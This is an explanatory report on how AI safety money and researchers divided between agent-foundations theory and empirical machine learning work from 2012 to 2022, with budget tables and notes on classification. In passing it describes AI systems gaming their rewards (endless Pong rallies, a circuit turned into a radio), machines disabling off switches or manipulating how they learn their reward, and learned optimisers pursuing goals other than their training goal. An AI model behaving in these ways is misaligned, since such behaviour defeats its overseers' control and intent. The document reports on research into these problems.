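# How early AI safety money and researchers divided between theory and empirical work, 2012–2022

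## The two research programmes and the takeoff question

AI safety is research on reducing the risks from artificial intelligence, especially the risk that people build a system more capable than themselves and then cannot control it. In 2012 the field consisted of little more than two small institutes, one in California and one in Oxford. By 2022 several hundred people worked in it, and its main focus had shifted from the mathematics of idealised agents to experiments on machine learning systems, which are programs that learn from data or trial and error.

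### A problem in agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason and decide, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The programme took shape when Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out six research topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Four were how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet proved, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. The other two were how to build an agent that accepts correction and shutdown, which they call corrigibility, and how an agent could learn what people value. The programme got its name later. In a July 2016 note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview*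 (2014), MIRI said it was retitling the document to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that it planned to pursue in parallel.

The question about unproved facts is called logical uncertainty. The definition of pi determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, so someone who is unsure could find out by calculation alone, without any new observations. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing anything.

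*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution that treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 30 per cent means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share at 30 cents. If the reasoner keeps that price for every digit, a trader who sells one share on each of a thousand digits collects $300, pays out about $100 (roughly one digit in ten is a 7), and can go on profiting this way indefinitely. Garrabrant and colleagues require, roughly, that no trader with limited tolerance for risk and a strategy that a computer can work out efficiently can make unlimited profits. If nobody has a quick way to predict the late digits of pi, prices that meet this requirement settle near 10 cents. They proved this and many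 other properties, and gave an algorithm that meets the requirement. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing resources and its good properties may take a very long time to appear.

The connection with safety is indirect. Soares and Fallenstein argue that any agent weighing the consequences of a plan is reasoning about logical facts it has not worked out, so nobody can vouch for its reasoning without first defining good reasoning of this kind. They compare the problem to chess, where Claude Shannon in 1950 described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut.

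### An experiment in machine learning safety

Machine learning safety is research on making machine learning systems behave as intended. It typically produces experiments, but some of it is theory, which complicates the counting later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, started from the difficulty of specifying a reward for some tasks. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to do whatever earns more of it. The score can serve as the reward in an arcade game, but it is much less clear what reward would get a robot to scramble an egg.

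The team let people supply the goal by making comparisons. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network fits a reward function to these choices, and the program trains on the fitted reward while fresh clips go to the person. If the predicted rewards over the two clips add up to A and B, the model puts the probability that the person prefers the first clip at

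e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and the program never got past the first level of Qbert when the feedback came from people. In the best-known result, the researchers had no reward function for a backflip but taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour.

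When the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. The team discovered this failure by running the system and watching it, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues had no system to run and reached their results by proof.

The two programmes overlapped more in people than in methods. Paul Christiano wrote a MIRI technical report on logical uncertainty three years before he was first author on the backflip paper.

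### Who did the work and who paid

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Its research programme was agent foundations. It has since moved towards policy and public outreach, a change it described in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. Its AI work was mainly on macrostrategy, meaning the large-scale course of AI development and what to do about it. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of budgets, MIRI and FHI did almost all the AI safety work of 2014. MIRI's agenda gave little weight to deep learning and FHI did little technical work of any kind, so there were few experiments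 in those years, and the main alternative to agent foundations was macrostrategy.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its researchers study how machines can learn what people want, using both formal models and experiments.

Google's DeepMind, based in London, and OpenAI, which started in 2015 with backing from Elon Musk and Sam Altman, both build advanced AI and employ safety researchers alongside its developers. Their safety teams were tiny at first. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had recently joined, and OpenAI had fewer.

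Two funders recur throughout the decade. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 and based around MIT, awarded grants in 2015 that paid for many small technical projects from 2016 onwards. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but this report uses the name it had at the time.

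### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. Here, a fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years. Writers define these terms differently, so they can easily talk past each other. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his categories as minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. Christiano defines slow takeoff by economic growth. In his definition, as quoted by AI Impacts, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even this slow takeoff would be an upheaval, and Bostrom might well call it moderate. A later report from Open Philanthropy measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate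 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

Bostrom's reason for taking speed seriously fits into one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point, which Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort. From then on, every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance climbs just as quickly. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The reading-group guide expressed doubt about his argument and identified its most controversial step as the claim that rapid progress before crossover would either become explosive by itself or bring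 crossover close.

Christiano (2018) argued for the slow view in *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that most of the disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds a powerful general AI.

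Takeoff speed also affects the choice of research, because researchers can experiment only on the weaker systems that exist beforehand. If takeoff lasts days, the last systems available for study may be far weaker than the one that matters, and may work differently. Nobody gets to watch a moderately dangerous system fail, repair it and try again. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about society's problems in general, that very rapid change leaves no time for slow trial and error. Safety work then has to hold for machines that no one has seen, so mathematics that applies to any reasoner is a natural candidate. If takeoff lasts years, people get a series of systems, each fairly similar to the next. A flaw like the endless Pong rallies shows up in a weak system, and somebody can fix it before it matters. In that case, a theory of ideal agents worked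 out early may describe a machine that nobody builds.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a person can back either theory or experiment without a view on takeoff speed. Soares and Fallenstein did not rest their agenda on the speed of takeoff. They held that even extensive testing would not be enough, because the stakes are so high and a system smarter than its makers may find strategies that no test anticipated. Their example is a search program that was asked to design an oscillator and instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. That worry applies even if takeoff is slow. The case for empirical work doesn't require a view on takeoff either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced capability, and reported that having even a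 primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

### From 2013 to 2022

*Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, treats 2013 as the start of a new period in which the field moved away from transhumanism (the movement to enhance humans with technology) and entered the mainstream. It lists most of the later events below.

- 2013: MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. It gave as reasons its comparative advantage in the subject, the difficulty of buying good strategic research, and the readiness of mathematicians to work on a crisply stated problem whether or not they shared its concerns. Takeoff speed was not on the list. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) added that no one else was going to make the technical progress. By the estimate in MIRI's *2013 in Review*,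 the institute produced about as much public research on "Friendly AI", its older name for the problem, in that year as in all previous years together.

- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and AI risk began to get wider public attention. MIRI confirmed its course in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), leaving most outreach and strategy to FHI and others, and brought out its technical agenda in December.

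- 2015: FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people worried about superintelligence. It also published an open letter on AI and made its first grants.

- 2016: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described accidents in terms that machine learning researchers could test. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward takes no account of vases. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in the same year.

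- 2020: OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, a large language model, which is a network trained to predict text. Safety researchers could now study one system that handled many kinds of task. Over the following year or so Amodei and others left OpenAI and started the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano left to found the Alignment Research Center.

- 2022: The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving money to AI safety. It collapsed along with the exchange in November, and many of the projects it had backed were left uncertain of their future. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month.

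These dates alone are not enough to place the change in 2016, when *Concrete Problems* appeared, or in 2020. A widely read paper may have had only three or four people working full time on the research behind it, and MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016. Dating the change requires knowing how the shares of money and working time going to agent foundations and machine learning safety shifted over the period.

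## What counts as theory, and a share of what

Theory's share of AI safety depends on what counts as theory and what total it is divided by, so people who agree on every fact about the field can still arrive at very different shares.

Suppose T is the amount of theoretical work in a given year, E the amount of empirical work, and U the amount that the person counting can't classify. The unit can be dollars, papers or full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. Theory's share is then

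s = T / (T + E + U)

If T, E and U are the amounts of theoretical, empirical and unclassified work, theory's share is at least T / (T + E + U), which counts none of the unclassified work as theory, and at most (T + U) / (T + E + U), which counts all of it. The gap between these bounds is U / (T + E + U), so if a quarter of the field can't be classified, the bounds are 25 percentage points apart, however carefully the rest is counted. Leaving out U gives T / (T + E), which always lies between the bounds but is correct only if the unclassified work divides in the same proportion as the rest.

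In an invented field of 20 researchers, six do theory, nine run experiments, and five work at an institute that keeps its research private. Theory's share is between 30 per cent (6/20) and 55 per cent (11/20). Leaving out the institute gives 40 per cent (6/15). If the institute starts publishing a year later and all five turn out to run experiments, theory's measured share falls from 40 to 30 per cent, although nobody has changed jobs.

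### Method and subject

"Theory versus empirical work" divides research by method, while "agent foundations versus machine learning" divides it by subject, meaning whether people study an idealised reasoner or systems that learn. The two divisions are easy to confuse because both separate logical induction from the backflipping robot, but a theorem about a learning algorithm is theory and not obviously agent foundations. If two of the six theorists in the invented field prove theorems of that kind, theory has at least 30 per cent of the field and agent foundations at least 20 per cent.

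People also use "agent foundations" more or less broadly. MIRI's 2014 agenda included corrigibility and the learning of human values, but according to the wiki entry *Agent foundations*, some people may use the name only for topics like decision theory and logical uncertainty. How to classify several of the hardest cases depends on which meaning is used.

| Work | By method | By subject |
|---|---|---|
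| CHAI's assistance games | Theory for the theorems, empirical for the experiments | Machine learning, or agent foundations in the broad sense |
| DeepMind's mathematical papers on interruptibility and incentives | Theory | Machine learning, or agent foundations in the broad sense |
| Christiano's theoretical work and the Alignment Research Center | Theory, with some empirical work at the center from 2022 | Machine learning |
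| The 2019 paper on learned optimisation | Theory | Machine learning, though MIRI filed it under agent foundations |
| Verification of neural networks | Both | Machine learning |

In an assistance game, a person and a machine work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine proposes the action and the person switches it off in the bad case, the average rises to 6. A machine that is unsure of the goal therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, as long as the person judges well. The argument is mathematics about an idealised agent, but it came from a group that also trains systems to infer what people want. MIRI (2016) described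 the work of Russell's students as research on value learning and corrigibility. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists a paper by Ryan Carey on how such a machine can lose its reason to obey among the year's agent foundations results.

DeepMind's work on interruptibility examined how stopping a machine while it learns can bias what it learns. Suppose a warehouse robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but its operators shut it down and carry it inside whenever it rains. It may learn to undervalue outdoor work. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI proved in 2016 that some standard learning algorithms avoid this bias and that others need only a small change. Armstrong later wrote a paper with three DeepMind researchers on when a system can manipulate the process by which it learns its reward. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020)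 listed that paper among the year's highlights because Armstrong was also a MIRI research associate. DeepMind, FHI and MIRI could therefore each count the paper as their own theoretical work, while a tally that classed DeepMind's whole safety team as empirical would leave it out.

Christiano's case is simpler. After the backflip paper, much of his work at OpenAI concerned how people could train a system on questions too hard for them to judge. At the Alignment Research Center, the first major report (2021) described a system that guards a diamond and can predict what the cameras will show. The researchers wanted to know how anyone could train the system to report what it knows about the diamond, and not just what the picture will look like, if a thief tampers with the cameras. They proposed training methods and looked for situations in which each would fail, all on paper. The subject is machine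 learning throughout. In 2022 the center added a team that tests language models, so from then on its total also has to be split between theory and empirical work.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* contains no experiments. It argues that training can produce a network that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one it was trained on. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use birth control. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists the paper under "subsystem alignment", one of the four categories into which MIRI then divided agent foundations. Three of the paper's five authors were outside collaborators and one was a MIRI intern, so MIRI's share of the work would be smaller if measured by staff time than if the whole paper were counted as MIRI's.

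Verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably for every input in some range, not just the inputs tested. One technique passes whole ranges through the network. For example, if an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a unit doubles it and subtracts 1, the output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the final range stays on one side of the threshold between two decisions, no input in the original range can change the decision. Verification produces a proof about one actual system, so it meets the definitions of both theory and empirical work. It makes sense to put it in U or report the share both ways.

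Most of these borderline cases use theoretical methods to study machine learning. A fall in the share of agent foundations therefore need not mean an equal fall in theory, because some theorists switched to writing theorems about machine learning.

### MIRI's total is not agent foundations

A common shortcut is to count all of MIRI's work as agent foundations. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts all ten of MIRI's FTEs in that category. The shortcut works well for 2013 to 2015, when MIRI was pursuing what Open Philanthropy called a "highly theoretical" agenda, but it becomes steadily less accurate after that.

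In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, based on the assumption that advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning (MIRI, 2016). Half the team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight problems. One was how a classifier can detect that its training data don't settle how to classify a new case. If every training photograph with a tank was taken under cloud and every one without a tank was taken in sunshine, a photograph of a tank in sunshine could belong to either class, and the system should ask.

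By August MIRI put the new agenda at "about half of our research efforts". That is consistent with the staff it named, five people (45 per cent) on the machine learning problems and six on the older ones, although several were associates or had yet to start. Half the effort from May to December is a third of the year's work. MIRI (2017) put its 2016 spending at $1.73 million, so if spending was proportional to researchers' time, roughly $0.6 million went to the machine learning agenda. That money still paid for theory, because MIRI's stated aim was to develop formal models and theoretical tools. The shortcut therefore describes the method of this work correctly, though not its subject.

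The agenda was short-lived. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and MIRI cut back the work that year. The agenda had produced few public results. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) rated progress in 2016 at 1 and 2 out of 5 for the two areas the agenda mainly addressed, and at 5 for logical uncertainty together with a closely related topic. Counting results would therefore give the agenda a much smaller share than counting hours. By the end of 2017, MIRI had also reclassified most of the agenda under "robust delegation", another category of agent foundations.

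From 2017 MIRI made a larger change, putting much of its effort into building software. It planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, most of them software engineers. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) describes the main themes, including a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small corrections, so that people could understand the resulting systems from the start. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

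This work is hard to classify under either division. The researchers built and tested software, which sounds empirical, but MIRI said the case for its progress still rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. As for subject, MIRI described the new work as continuous with agent foundations and told readers who were unexcited by logical induction that they probably wouldn't like it either. It wasn't research on existing machine learning systems. It can reasonably be taken out of the agent foundations total, but it belongs in U rather than in the machine learning total.

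MIRI called the new research directions its largest focus of the period, which could mean 70 per cent of the work or, with several programmes running, well under half. Its reviews break spending down by type of expense, not by research programme. Staff numbers allow a rough check. MIRI (2019) expected to have 20 researchers by February 2020, nine of them (45 per cent) recruited under the expansion plan. But new recruits are a poor proxy for people working on the new directions. Evan Hubinger, one of the nine, worked on theory, while Soares and Yudkowsky, who had been at MIRI for years, worked mainly on the new directions.

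Total spending grew from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. If the new directions took between 30 and 70 per cent of the 2020 figure, the shortcut overstates that year's spending on agent foundations by between $2.2 million and $5.2 million. Some of the money didn't go to research. In 2018, about $300,000 went on a new office and $54,000 on grants to people retraining for safety work, together more than 9 per cent of that year's spending.

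MIRI's publications don't show how its research divided between theory and empirical work, because it stopped publishing most of that research. It had kept a growing part private since early 2017, and in November 2018 it announced that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. It worried that a real advance in understanding might help people build powerful AI sooner. It had also noticed that researchers thought more freely in private, and it doubted that half-formed ideas were much use to outsiders. It expected the policy to weaken the feedback it received and make it harder to attract staff and donors.

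The work MIRI released was mostly theory, such as new mathematical frameworks for describing agents, and MIRI warned that this public work was unrepresentative of the whole. Readers of its papers would have seen an institute of mathematicians during the years when its largest project was software. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), an outside survey, described MIRI as focused on mathematics research.

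At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the new directions had "largely failed" and that it was looking for others. It later wrote that in 2021 and 2022 it gave smaller-scale support to both programmes and that the agent foundations team stayed the same size. The shortcut is still unreliable for those years because much of the staff's effort went into searching for a new plan and writing up their general views.

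### Three denominators

The choice of total matters just as much. If the invented field also has ten people working on macrostrategy and policy, theory's minimum share is 6/20, or 30 per cent, of technical safety, but 6/30, or 20 per cent, of all safety work. If the total instead excludes those ten and includes 30 academics who study the reliability of machine learning without calling it AI safety, three of them theorists, the minimum is 9/50, or 18 per cent. Agent foundations makes up 20, 13 and 8 per cent of the three totals, assuming that none of the academics work on it.

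In 2014, when MIRI and FHI did almost all AI safety work, agent foundations made up nearly all of technical safety but a much smaller part of safety as a whole. All safety work is the right denominator for measuring how donors divided their money among every approach, but a poor one for comparing theory with experiment, because a burst of policy hiring would lower both shares at once.

What counts as technical safety is open to dispute. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts ten FTEs at FHI as miscellaneous technical research, although FHI's AI work was mainly macrostrategy. In 2018, MIRI judged that most research motivated by the dangers of advanced AI was outreach and field-building. It included people who chose technical problems partly to draw others into the field, though most other observers would call their papers technical. According to *Methodology*, the notes to a 2025 review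 of "technical AGI safety", the reviewers let one piece of work appear under several headings, so shares calculated from their lists could add up to more than 100 per cent. They also changed their main division between the 2024 and 2025 editions, so a trend across the two might reflect only the new headings.

Whether to include academics who don't use the label depends on what the share is for. If it is meant to show how much relevant knowledge exists, there is good reason to include them, because a method that makes networks more reliable is equally useful whatever its inventor was worried about. Even then, the boundary is unclear. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) treats assuring a system's performance and aligning its goals with human goals as separate problems. MIRI would have left out most reliability research because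 it thought even great progress there would leave advanced systems too opaque to align.

Estimates of how many such academics there are also vary widely, and the group may be so large that a small change in its definition could add or remove far more work than MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind produced together. Much of these academics' research would have gone ahead even if nobody had worried about superintelligence, so it is weak evidence of how people who did worry chose between theory and experiment. The best denominator for that question is technical safety work by people who saw themselves as working on safety.

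## Adding up organisations' budgets

Charities publish accounts, and outsiders can estimate a company's spending on safety from the number of researchers it employs. Together, these figures give the field's total spending and each group's share of it.

An analyst lists the organisations working on AI safety, finds out what each one spent in a given year, and estimates how much of that went on safety. The analyst then divides each organisation's safety spending among fields such as technical research and strategy, and adds up the total for each field. For example, an institute that spends $1 million a year, with 60 per cent going on AI safety and three-quarters of that on strategy, adds $450,000 to strategy and $150,000 to technical research. The $1 million comes from the institute's accounts, but the two fractions are the analyst's judgement, usually made after looking at the institute's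 projects.

### Spending from 2014 to 2016

Sebastian Farquhar made an estimate of this kind in early 2017, and AI Impacts republished it that February from the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. He counted organisations that described themselves as working on AI safety, along with some that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation worked on several subjects, he estimated the AI part from its mix of projects. He also tried to count money in the year when the work took place, which can be well after a funder announces a grant. His figures, in millions of dollars, were:

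| Field | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| All technical | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
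| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | not estimated |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. The table doesn't give MIRI's share, but it can be worked out. MIRI and FHI accounted for almost all of the 2014 spending, in roughly equal parts, so the $0.95 million for technical research must be essentially MIRI's budget, and the $0.80 million for strategy must be FHI's spending on AI. MIRI's share that year was therefore 54 per cent. It spent about $1.65 million in 2015, or 50 per cent of the total, and $1.75 million in 2016, or 27 per cent.

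MIRI's budget grew by 84 per cent in two years while its share of the field's spending halved, and nearly all of that fall came in 2016. The field spent $3.28 million more that year than in 2015. Universities accounted for $1.22 million of the increase, industry for $0.90 million, strategy for $0.57 million and MIRI for only about $0.10 million. Agent foundations' share fell without anyone needing to cut its funding, because new groups arrived with their own money and grew faster than MIRI.

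MIRI's share of technical safety spending fell from about 100 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2015 and 38 per cent in 2016. Excluding the third of its 2016 effort that went to the machine learning agenda leaves roughly $1.15 million for agent foundations, or 25 per cent of technical safety spending and 18 per cent of all safety spending.

Theory as a whole had a larger share, because MIRI's machine learning agenda was also theoretical. If everyone in industry ran experiments, theory's share of technical spending in 2016 was between 38 per cent (if no university money went to theory) and 64 per cent (if all of it did). The upper figure could be higher, because DeepMind's researchers also published proofs. Farquhar sorted university projects by field, not method, so his totals can't narrow this range.

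Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but his table shows growth of 61 per cent. If 20 per cent is right, strategy budgets came to about $1.1 million that year, the total was about $6.2 million, and MIRI's share was 28 per cent. The discrepancy makes little difference to MIRI's share, but it matters a good deal to anyone studying macrostrategy.

### How much depends on the assumptions

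Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Farquhar estimated how much time their researchers spent on it and multiplied by $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. He called both figures very rough. His $1.60 million for 2016 corresponds to 5.3 people working all year. That looks high compared with his own staff estimates of only a handful of people at the companies at the end of the year, most of whom had recently joined DeepMind.

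The price is just as uncertain. With the number of people fixed at 5.3, MIRI's share in 2016 changes with the price as follows:

| Cost per industry researcher | Total spending | MIRI's share of all safety | MIRI's share of technical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $5.76 million | 30 per cent | 45 per cent |
| $300,000 | $6.56 million | 27 per cent | 38 per cent |
| $600,000 | $8.16 million | 21 per cent | 28 per cent |

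Halving the assumed price raises MIRI's share of all safety spending by less than four percentage points. Even with industry left out altogether, the share still falls from 64 per cent in 2015 to 35 per cent in 2016. The fall therefore doesn't depend on the assumed price, but the size of the share does, particularly for technical safety spending, where plausible prices put MIRI's share anywhere from just over a quarter to nearly a half.

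High industry costs create a second problem. Several leading researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI in this period. Farquhar warned that moving from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI could raise a person's cost in his figures roughly tenfold, with no matching change in what the person achieved. If a theorist made such a move and kept proving theorems, total spending would rise and MIRI's share of it would fall, even though the balance between theory and experiment had not changed.

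Tenfold is probably too much for someone leaving MIRI, however. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, so its budget came to $250,000 per fellow, including administration and all other expenses. Pricing industry researchers at the same $250,000 would put MIRI's share at 28 per cent, almost the same as before. For this one comparison, measuring in dollars and measuring in working time therefore produce similar results.

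The treatment of the FLI grants is a more serious weakness. FLI awarded them in 2015, but universities are slow to pass money on, so Farquhar assumed that every recipient spent none of its grant that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. If all of the $1.22 million that universities spent in 2016 came from FLI, their FLI grants totalled about $3.3 million.

Spreading that sum evenly over three years would make little difference, leaving MIRI's share in 2016 at 27 per cent. Counting the whole $3.3 million in 2015, when FLI awarded it, would bring total spending to about $6.6 million in 2015 and $5.3 million in 2016. MIRI's share would then rise from 25 to 33 per cent, and agent foundations would appear to receive a growing share of spending in 2016. Farquhar's choice is better for measuring work, since a grant pays for no research until somebody spends it. Counting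 grants by award date measures funders' decisions, which come earlier.

He left out people who worked on verification, transparency or the control of software for reasons other than AI safety. This divides university research oddly, since a verification project could count if FLI paid for it but not if a national science agency paid for much the same work. Including all such research would make the fall in MIRI's share in 2016 much smaller, because MIRI would already have been a small part of a large field in 2014.

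Regranting can inflate the total. If a donor gives $1 million to FLI, which passes it to FHI, the same money can be counted two or even three times. Farquhar tried to record money only where the work took place. For example, he listed a strategy centre at FHI under FHI, although Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for it through FLI. He thought some double counting might remain, which would make the total too large and MIRI's share too small.

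### The forecast for 2017

Farquhar forecast spending of $10.5 million in 2017, 60 per cent more than in 2016. His table adds up to only $9.09 million, partly because it has no figure for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian charity that teaches reasoning skills and had just announced a closer focus on AI. Adding the $1 million he assumed for CFAR in his charts brings the total to about $10.1 million, which leaves $0.4 million unexplained.

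CFAR spent $920,000 in 2015, but almost none of that appears in the earlier columns. Part of the forecast growth therefore came from counting an organisation that already existed. Without CFAR, the forecast rise is 39 per cent. Counting CFAR's full budget in 2015 as well would have cut MIRI's share that year from 50 to 39 per cent, so the apparent size of the later fall in MIRI's share depends partly on when CFAR is first counted as an AI safety organisation.

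Farquhar's forecast that non-profits would spend $2.08 million on technical research was almost exactly right. MIRI, which he described as the only non-profit doing such research, spent just under $2.1 million. That was 23 per cent of his $9.09 million total, or 20 per cent of his $10.5 million total, so MIRI's share kept falling if the rest of his forecast was also right.

Nobody has published a matching total for what the field spent in 2017, and most of the forecast can't be checked. Figures are available for MIRI; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American group that studies several dangers to civilisation; AI Impacts; and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Even with all of GCRI's budget and the AI part of CSER's, their combined total is only about $2.7 million. Companies did not disclose their spending, which was the forecast's largest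 source of technical funding.

Farquhar also warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when FLI's grants and the grants to FHI were due to end. It didn't come. FLI made a second, smaller round of grants, Open Philanthropy gave FHI new money for several years, and MIRI's spending rose by almost 80 per cent.

### Back to 2012 and 2013

American charities file yearly tax returns that record their total spending, so MIRI's budget can be traced back before 2014. But the total is a poor measure of its research in those years. In 2012 MIRI still ran the Singularity Summit, a public conference on future technology, which it handed to another organisation at the end of that year. Counting all of MIRI's spending as mathematics would overstate the funding for agent foundations in 2012.

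How much this matters depends on whether MIRI's share is measured against all safety research or only technical safety research. Suppose MIRI and FHI each spent as much in 2012 as in 2014, and $300,000 of MIRI's spending went on a conference. Excluding the conference would lower MIRI's share of all safety research from 54 to 45 per cent. Its share of technical safety research would stay close to 100 per cent, because there was hardly any other technical work. The technical share for 2012 and 2013 is therefore fairly reliable even without an exact budget. However, it is very weak evidence of donors' preferences, because they had almost nowhere else to send money for technical research.

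### Forward to 2021

From 2016 to 2021 a pseudonymous donor published a yearly review that compared AI safety organisations' research with their budgets, to help other donors decide where to give. The following table, in millions of dollars, draws on these reviews, MIRI's own accounts and Farquhar's estimate for 2014. Ought was a San Francisco non-profit that tested whether people and machines could answer hard questions by breaking them into easy ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk studied how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, and its figures are for the foundation it belonged to.

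| Organisation | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 3.75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | about 7.5 |
| CHAI | – | – | – | – | 1.45 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Ought | – | – | – | – | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| FHI | 0.80 | – | 1.38 | – | – | – | – | – |
| CSER | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| GCRI | – | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
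| AI Impacts | – | – | – | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | – | – | – | – | 0.84 | 1.13 | – | – |

A dash means there is no comparable figure, not that the organisation spent nothing. Most of the figures are whole budgets, including work on other subjects. In 2017, for instance, a little under half of CSER's budget went on AI. FHI's 2014 figure covers only its AI work, but its 2016 figure covers all its work, so the rise between them doesn't measure growth.

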